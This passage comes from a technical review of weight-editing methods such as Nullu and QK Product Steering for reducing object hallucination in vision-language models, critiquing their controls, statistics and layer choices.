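The measured averages are a little lower than expected for 100 vectors drawn evenly from all directions, which would rarely average below 0.026. The sampling may have favoured some directions, but the gap is too small to affect the comparison.

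Squared length is easier to interpret because the squares for separate directions add up to 1. At layer 17, 0.269² is about 0.07, so only 7% of the squared length lies in the subspace. At layer 32, the share is about 15%. These shares are some 70 to 150 times what chance would give, so the differences between the two models' features do align with the subspace, though they lie mostly outside it.

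The alignment is partly built in, because the edit creates the differences that the test measures. An edit along any direction would pass. For example, if the edit removes the component along v = (0.6, 0.8) from the output (1, 2), the difference points exactly along v, so after scaling its projected length is 1. If the edit instead removes the component along (1, 0), a direction chosen without any data, the difference is (1, 0), and its projected length along that direction is also 1.

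The measured values should have been higher if the two models had processed the same text. Layer 17 is the first edited layer, so its input would have been identical in both models, and a projection on its output would have given a length of exactly 1. The measured 0.269 suggests that each model processed its own caption, in which case every changed word contributes to the difference. It could also mean that the edit acts on the layer's input instead of its output. Yang and colleagues don't specify which text the models processed.

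The 100 images were all chosen from cases where the edit succeeded, so the test also can't show whether the alignment is weaker when the edit fails or when the original caption had no false objects to remove. If the alignment is equally strong in those cases, it is unrelated to the edit's success.

Random vectors are also a weak baseline. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and the SVD picks out directions with large variation, so the difference in hidden states between two accurate captions of the same photograph might also project strongly onto the subspace. That difference would be a fairer baseline. A better test would be to record the unedited model's hidden states on new images, just before it names false objects and just before it names real ones, and check whether the two groups differ along V.

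### Changing the number of directions

The full results of Yang and colleagues' rank test on LLaVA-1.5 include CHAIR_I and BLEU:

| Directions removed per layer | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.2% | 7.2% | 15.3 |
| 4 | 15.2% | 5.3% | 15.7 |
| 8 | 17.8% | 5.9% | 15.2 |
| 16 | 17.2% | 6.3% | 14.8 |

As with HIME and VCE, removing the first two directions has almost no effect, removing the next two produces the whole improvement, and removing the next four reverses about half of it. Going from 8 to 16 directions slightly lowers the share of captions that contain false objects but raises the share of mentioned objects that are false.

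Chance explains these scores more simply than the idea that the third and fourth directions carry hallucination while the others carry something else. Yang and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores, but the unedited model's CHAIR_S varied by ±2.8 points between runs with greedy decoding, which is more than the gap between ranks 4 and 8. If each score in the table came from a separate set of 500 photographs, differences this large would arise about one time in five even if rank had no effect. If each score is an average over three such sets, as the matching headline score suggests, they would arise less than one time in a hundred. Rank would then matter, but the order of neighbouring scores would still be uncertain.

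Yang and colleagues conclude that the subspace can have a low-rank structure because rank 4 scored best. But one of the four ranks they tested would have scored best whatever the structure. The singular values would be more direct evidence. If the first four singular directions accounted for most of the total squared length of the caption differences, the differences would be low-rank, though they could still reflect style rather than hallucination.

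The ranks used for other models don't suggest a natural size for the subspace either. Yang and colleagues removed twice as many directions from mPLUG-Owl2 for captions as for yes/no questions, but a subspace that held the model's tendency to hallucinate should have the same number of dimensions in both tests. The variation makes more sense if rank just controls the strength of the edit.

Cheraghian and colleagues found a much smoother pattern with their run-time method, which uses several subspaces. As they raised the number of directions in each subspace from 1 to 64, CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 fell at every step, from 16.2% to 11.3%, with no point at which the hallucinated part ran out. BLEU, which measures similarity to human captions, stayed near 15.6 up to four directions and then dropped to 12.7. They suggest that larger subspaces also remove meaning that the model needs for a faithful description,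 and they settled on four. These results are what one would expect if the method were gradually removing content of every kind.

### Changing the layers

Yang and colleagues also kept the rank at 4 and edited fewer layers:

| Layers | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–32 | 15.2% | 5.3% | 15.7 |
| 24–32 | 16.2% | 5.6% | 15.1 |
| 28–32 | 18.2% | 6.3% | 15.1 |
| 31–32 | 16.4% | 5.6% | 15.1 |

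Editing only the last layer or two did better than editing a longer range that includes them. The final row may cover just one layer, if its range excludes its last number as the full range does. These differences are also small. With 500 separate photographs per score, chance alone would produce a spread this wide more than half the time, so we can't tell from the table which layers matter.

The last row's CHAIR_S is 3.1 points below the unedited model's 19.5% with beam search, about 70% of the full edit's reduction. After the last layer, the model can't use the image again for the word it is choosing, so removing a component there changes only the scores of the possible next words. In the toy vocabulary, removing 2.2 units along v lowers the score of "nearby" by 4.8 and that of "fork" by 0.9, and raises that of "the" by 3.1, ignoring the final rescaling. The scores change most for the words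 that decode from v and for those at its opposite end. For layer 31, the published words include "closer", "position", "another" and "left". If the last row's result holds up on more images, much of Nullu's benefit could come from steering LLaVA-1.5 away from certain phrases, with fewer false objects as a consequence.

Removing random directions from the same feed-forward weights would be a natural but weak control. Researchers have used random edits this way for attention weights, but four random directions out of 4,096 hold only about 0.1% of a typical output's squared length. Removing them would probably change nothing, so Nullu could beat this control merely by choosing directions the model uses heavily. A harder control would remove the four strongest directions in the differences between two true captions of each image, one longer than the other. If CHAIR fell just as far, Nullu's effect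 would not depend on the false objects in its contrast pairs.

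## Editing attention weights, with random edits as a control

Nullu and most of its successors learn their directions from pairs of captions or images, so the directions can reflect caption length, wording or image noise as well as hallucination. QK Product Steering, which Tiwari and colleagues introduced in June 2026, needs no examples. It removes the strongest patterns in a model's attention weights, on the hypothesis that these patterns encode the language prior. The calculation uses no information about hallucination, so the evidence for the method has to come from how the edited models behave. Tiwari and colleagues also applied the same edit to randomly chosen patterns, a control missing from the tests of Nullu, HIME and MPD.

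### Matching rules inside an attention head

The query matrix W_q turns token i's vector x_i into a short query vector, and the key matrix W_k turns token j's vector x_j into a short key vector. The dot product of the query and key is the attention score x_iᵀ M x_j, where M = W_qᵀW_k is the query-key product. This score sets how much token i takes from token j.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the running vector has 3,584 numbers but a query or key has only 128, so M has at most 128 non-zero singular values. SVD writes M as a sum of modes:

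M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode adds σ to the score when token i has one unit along u and token j has one unit along v, so the modes with the largest σ influence the score most.

Suppose tokens have only two features, and

M = [0 5; 1 0]

The first mode has σ = 5, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so a token with the first feature attends strongly to tokens with the second. The second mode has σ = 1 and swaps u and v, so a token with the second feature attends less strongly to tokens with the first. If both tokens have both features, the score is 5 + 1 = 6.

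QK Product Steering multiplies the k largest singular values by 1 − α. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, the score falls to 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. Setting α = 1 removes the first mode and lowers the score to 1, while α = 2 reverses the mode's sign and lowers the score to −4. The main results use α = 1, with k = 3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B and k = 1 for InternVL3-8B. The edit covers every attention head in the middle third of the layers and takes 6 to 10 seconds on one Nvidia A100 graphics card.

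### Why only the queries change

The model stores W_q and W_k rather than M, so the method has to turn the edited product M* back into weights. Changing the keys would have side effects, because all three models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key heads in each layer, so a change to one key head would affect seven query heads. Tiwari and colleagues therefore keep W_k fixed and calculate a change to W_q alone:

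ΔW_q = (W_kW_kᵀ + λI)⁻¹ W_k (M* − M)ᵀ

The small number λ keeps the matrix inversion numerically stable. Without it, and if the rows of W_k are independent, the formula simplifies. Let the columns of U be the vectors u of the damped modes. Then M* = (I − αUUᵀ)M, and the new query weights are

W_q* = W_q(I − αUUᵀ)

With α = 1, this is the same kind of projection as Nullu's, and with a smaller α it resembles HIME's graded version. Here the projection acts on the query matrix's input, and each head has its own directions. In the toy example with α = 1, the first feature has no effect on the head's query.

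Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model position. These models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so M in the simplified formula gives the exact score only when the two positions are the same. The edited head ignores the directions in U at any distance, but the strongest modes for an image token hundreds of positions back may be different.

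### Mutual and directional attention

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part Ω:

S = (M + Mᵀ) ÷ 2

Ω = (M − Mᵀ) ÷ 2

In the toy example,

S = [0 3; 3 0]

Ω = [0 2; −2 0]

Let token i have only the first feature and token j only the second. The score is 5 when i attends to j and 1 when j attends to i. S contributes 3 in both cases, while Ω adds 2 in the first and subtracts 2 in the second. Tiwari and colleagues interpret S as mutual similarity of content and Ω as the directional part of attention. They edited each part separately to see which one matters for hallucination. They removed twice as many modes from Ω as from S, which makes sense because the singular values of an antisymmetric matrix come in equal pairs.

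Keeping the keys fixed prevents a clean separation. Suppose a head's queries read only the first feature and its keys read only the second:

M = [0 4; 0 0]

The symmetric part has a mode with value 2 along (1, 1) ÷ √2, and removing it would subtract 1 from all four entries of M. But the keys don't read the first feature, so the first column of M has to stay zero. A change to the queries can only subtract 1 from the second column, which gives

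M* = [0 3; 0 −1]

The edit makes only half of the intended change, and it also shrinks the antisymmetric part from 2 to 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues note that for these variants the update is only the closest available approximation to the intended change. Their "symmetric-only" edit therefore also changes the antisymmetric part somewhat.

### A clear fall in one model of three

Tiwari and colleagues tested the edits on 4,946 COCO validation photographs, with greedy decoding and captions of about 200 tokens. The table gives the scores they label CHAIR_S.

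| Model | Unedited | Top modes | Random modes | Symmetric only | Antisymmetric only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.44% | 28.56% | 31.33% | 29.53% | 31.60% |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.81% | 33.23% | 33.97% | 33.43% | 33.98% |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.14% | 33.81% | 34.00% | 34.10% | 35.09% |

Removing the top modes lowered the score by 9.2% on Qwen, 1.7% on InternVL3 and 1.0% on Pixtral. These average 4.0%, the figure in the abstract, but Qwen accounts for most of it. Removing random modes changed the score by less than 0.2 points on every model. On Pixtral, removing the top modes did only 0.19 points better than removing random ones.

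The appendix gives 95% confidence intervals for some of the differences. Tiwari and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the images with replacement and comparing the edited and unedited captions of the same images each time. On Qwen, the symmetric-only edit lowered CHAIR_S by 2.17 points on 1,000 images, with an interval from 1.33 to 2.95. For removing the top modes on Pixtral, the CHAIR_S interval includes zero, running from a fall of 0.85 points to a rise of 0.17, while the CHAIR_I interval is a fall of 0.33 to 1.26 points.

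There is no interval for Qwen's fall of 2.88 points or for any InternVL3 result. The interval on 1,000 images extends about 0.8 points each way, so with five times as many images it should extend roughly 0.4. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain Qwen's result, but InternVL3's fall of 0.58 points is close to that 0.4-point margin.

Qwen's score also fell steadily as the edit became stronger. With three symmetric modes, it fell by 0.56, 1.02, 1.39 and 2.17 points at α = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The reduction was close to two points per unit of α at every strength, which is good evidence that the edit caused the improvement on this model.

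Tiwari and colleagues write that the symmetric edit works best with three modes, but their scores show larger reductions with one mode (2.38 points) and with five (2.93 points).

They also conclude that the antisymmetric part carries no hallucination signal. That conclusion depends on the choice to remove six modes, which lowered CHAIR_S by only 0.12 points in the 1,000-image test. Removing two modes lowered it by 1.41 points, and removing twelve lowered it by 1.67. The table gives Pixtral a score of 35.09% after the antisymmetric edit, a rise of 0.95 points, but the appendix reports a fall of 0.10 points. A mistyped digit would explain the difference. If the appendix is right, the antisymmetric edit was no worse than the symmetric one on Pixtral.

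### What a CHAIR_I of 65% means

The unedited models have a CHAIR_I of 63% to 65%, far above the 5% to 12% in Akl and colleagues' tests. Tiwari and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

The scores labelled CHAIR_S can't be shares of captions, because unedited Qwen scored 32.75% on the 1,000-image sample, which would be 327.5 captions. The two labels are most likely swapped, so that about 31% of the objects Qwen mentions are false and about 65% of its captions contain a false object. Qwen named 2.54 objects per caption in another test, which would mean about 0.8 false objects per caption, or 1.2 in each affected caption. If the labels were correct as printed, each affected caption would contain more than five false objects on average.

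Swapping the labels leaves some discrepancies. In a separate test on 100 images, 291 of 505 object words (58%) counted as false. This is closer to 65% than to 31%, although Tiwari and colleagues may have picked images with many errors. Even 31% is several times the usual rate. The long captions may be part of the reason, but the answer key may also be stricter than the standard one, for example if it leaves out the human captions.

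If the labels are swapped, the main result is a fall in the share of mentioned objects that are false. The share of captions with a false object fell less, from 65.3% to 63.8% on Qwen, and stayed at 63.0% on InternVL3. The symmetric-only edit raised that share slightly on Qwen, to 65.8%.

### Equal numbers of modes, unequal changes

The random control removes as many modes as the main edit, but it changes the weights less. In the first toy example, the squared singular values are 25 and 1, so removing the first mode changes the weights 25 times as much, in squared size, as removing the second. In a real head, the main edit removes the three largest of 128 modes, while the control removes three chosen at random, which will usually be much smaller.

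The control therefore shows that removing a few arbitrary modes isn't enough to lower CHAIR. But any change to the same weights that is as large as removing the top modes might have a similar effect, so the control can't establish that those modes carry a language prior. The other control, removing the smallest modes, changes the weights even less and has the same weakness.

A fairer control would be a random edit scaled up to change the weights as much as the main edit does. Tiwari and colleagues used such an edit in a test of word probabilities, but they report no CHAIR score for it. They also describe an edit that doubles the top modes instead of removing them. If these modes encode a harmful prior, doubling them should increase hallucination, but they give no score for this edit either.

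### Costs on broader tests

The table compares the total MME score and accuracy on the 900 questions in MMMU's validation set.

| Model | MME, unedited | MME, top modes | MME, random | MMMU, unedited | MMMU, top modes | MMMU, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,339.2 | 2,293.3 | 2,332.8 | 51.6% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2,388.0 | 2,377.2 | 2,367.0 | 54.3% | 54.7% | 54.8% |
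| Pixtral-12B | 2,009.1 | 2,018.6 | 1,963.2 | 45.4% | 43.1% | 45.7% |

Pixtral's MMMU score fell the most, from 45.4% to 43.1%, or 21 fewer correct answers. The symmetric and antisymmetric edits also lowered its score, to 44.1% and 42.5%, but the random edit didn't. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge this exception to their finding that the edit broadly preserves general ability. Pixtral's CHAIR_S fell by only a third of a point, too little to justify the drop in its MMMU score.

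Qwen lost 46 points on MME after the edit, compared with 6 after the random edit. But the appendix lists a score of 2,344.4 for what should be the same edit, a gain of 5 points. That score and the MMMU score listed with it are almost the same as those for the symmetric-only edit, so the two versions may have been mixed up there. The edit's effect on Qwen's MME score will be unclear until someone repeats the test.

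Stronger edits clearly damage the model. Removing six modes instead of three lowered Qwen's MMMU score to 47.1%, and reversing three modes with α = 2 lowered it to 43.8%. Such settings also reduce hallucination the most. In a search over 122 settings, the lowest CHAIR_S, 24.78% on 500 images, used six modes and α = 2. Tiwari and colleagues chose the milder default to limit the damage.

On yes/no questions, the changes were small. F1 on POPE rose by 0.5 points for Qwen and 0.2 for the other two models, but the random edit lowered Qwen's score by 0.9 points, so gains of this size are weak evidence that the edit helps. On HallusionBench, accuracy rose by about 0.7 points for Qwen and Pixtral and fell by 0.4 for InternVL3.

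### Early, middle and late layers

Tiwari and colleagues chose the middle layers before running any caption test. For each head, they calculated the top three modes' share of the total squared singular values:

E₃ = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_r²)

where r is the number of modes. If E₃ is 0.1, removing the three modes leaves 90% of the head's product by this measure. In the first few layers E₃ reached 0.36 on Qwen and 0.71 on Pixtral. In all three models it was lowest in the middle third and rose slightly towards the end. A middle-layer edit should therefore disturb the model least.

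They then tested the choice on Qwen with 2,000 images, removing three modes from every head in each group of layers.

| Layers edited | Change in CHAIR_S | Change in CHAIR_I | Objects named per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.54 |
| Early | −28.81 | −66.60 | 0.00 |
| Middle | −3.04 | −2.06 | 2.67 |
| Late | +0.09 | −2.41 | 2.62 |
| All | −28.81 | −66.60 | 0.00 |

Editing the early layers, or all layers, destroyed the model's captions. They mentioned no COCO objects, so both CHAIR scores fell to zero. The middle-layer edit also lowered CHAIR_S, but not by reducing the number of objects mentioned, which rose slightly.

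The late edit left CHAIR_S unchanged, so Tiwari and colleagues say that late layers have little effect. But the late edit lowered CHAIR_I slightly more than the middle edit did. If the CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I labels are swapped, the late edit reduced the share of captions with false objects at least as much as the middle edit did. The test therefore rules out the early layers more convincingly than it separates the middle layers from the late ones.

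It also removes three modes from each layer it edits, although three modes make up a much larger share of the weights in early layers. Removing the same share of each layer's weights would show whether early layers are especially fragile or the edit there was too strong.

### More attention to the image, later in the model

To see how the edit works, Tiwari and colleagues compared how much attention the edited and unedited Qwen gave to image tokens across 200 images. For each image, both models received the same prompt, followed by the caption the unedited model had written, so any difference in attention must come from the weights. Nullu's test of feature differences probably did not hold the text constant in this way.

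The edit covers layers 9 to 17 of 28, counting from zero. Attention before layer 9 was necessarily unchanged. In the edited layers, some heads attended to the image more and others less, by up to 0.48 percentage points, and the average change was close to zero. Attention to the image rose in every layer from 18 to 27, by about 0.4 percentage points on average, with the largest rises in layers 19 and 20. The symmetric-only edit had a similar effect, while the antisymmetric-only edit had almost none.

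Image tokens received about 13% of the attention just before object words in the middle layers. If their share is similar in the later layers, a rise of 0.4 points is an increase of about 3%. Tiwari and colleagues don't report the shift for a random edit in this comparison, so it isn't certain that only editing the top modes produces it. The model may also attend more to the image without making better use of it. Raising image attention directly in layers 18 to 27 by the same amount, without editing the middle layers, would test whether the shift is enough to reduce hallucination.

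They also tested two simpler explanations on 100 images. The first was that the edit makes false object words less probable at the point where the unedited model wrote them. The log-probability of false words fell by only 0.004, a 0.4% drop in probability, while real object words became about 5% less probable. With the earlier text held fixed, the edit therefore slightly raises the probability of false words relative to real ones.

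The second possibility was that the model attends more to the image just before it names an object. In the edited model, image tokens received 12.5% of the attention before false words and 12.9% before real ones, within 0.2 percentage points of the results for random edits. But this measurement covers only the middle layers, where the average shift is near zero, so it doesn't rule out a rise in the later layers just before an object word.

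Tiwari and colleagues propose that the effect builds up over a long caption. A small shift changes the word greedy decoding chooses only when two words are nearly tied, but one changed word alters everything that follows. If the shift changed the choice at 0.5% of steps, 63% of captions would differ after 200 steps, while a one-word answer would almost always stay the same. This explains why captions change more than answers on MME or MMMU, but not why captions become more accurate or why Pixtral's MMMU score fell.

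The published examples show changes throughout the captions. For a photograph of two women eating pizza on a couch, the unedited model described one as sitting on a chair, and the edited model correctly named the couch. In four of the eight examples, the caption also switched from ordinary paragraphs to a list with headings. Across the full set, 756 captions (15%) lost at least one false object, gained no new ones and kept every real object. Tiwari and colleagues don't say how many captions got worse by the same standard.

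### Which layers to edit

The results on depth conflict with those for feed-forward weights. Qwen's layers 9 to 17 correspond to roughly layers 10 to 20 of LLaVA-1.5, which has 32. HIME did best on LLaVA-1.5 when it edited only layers 20 to 32, and Akl and colleagues describe the middle layers as the most robust to hallucination in one of two conflicting figure captions. Nullu edits the later half of the model, but Yang and colleagues compared only late ranges, so their results don't show whether middle or late layers are better to edit.

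The conflict may arise partly because the methods edit different weights. Attention weights control which tokens a layer draws on, so editing them in the middle layers can change what all the later layers receive, while an edit near the end has few layers left to influence. Feed-forward weights add content directly to the running vector, and what they add near the end goes almost straight into the scores for the next word. The middle layers could therefore be the best place to redirect attention, and the late layers the best place to suppress words.

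HIME's score compares the sizes of attention weights for true and false captions, while E₃ describes only the weight matrices. A layer can therefore have a low E₃, and so be safe to edit lightly, whether or not it is robust in HIME's sense. The caption tests also differ, because Tiwari and colleagues used greedy decoding, a newer model and captions about three times as long.

The findings may be compatible. Akl and colleagues link the benefit of late edits to earlier evidence that the model attends less to the image "during the late decoding phase". QK Product Steering changes the middle layers, but the rise in attention to the image appears in the later ones. Both methods could therefore be correcting the same weakness in the later layers, QK Product Steering by redirecting attention earlier in the model and the late edits by removing what the feed-forward weights add. Testing this would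 require applying both edits to one model, moving each through the same ranges of layers, and keeping the size of the change and the caption length constant.
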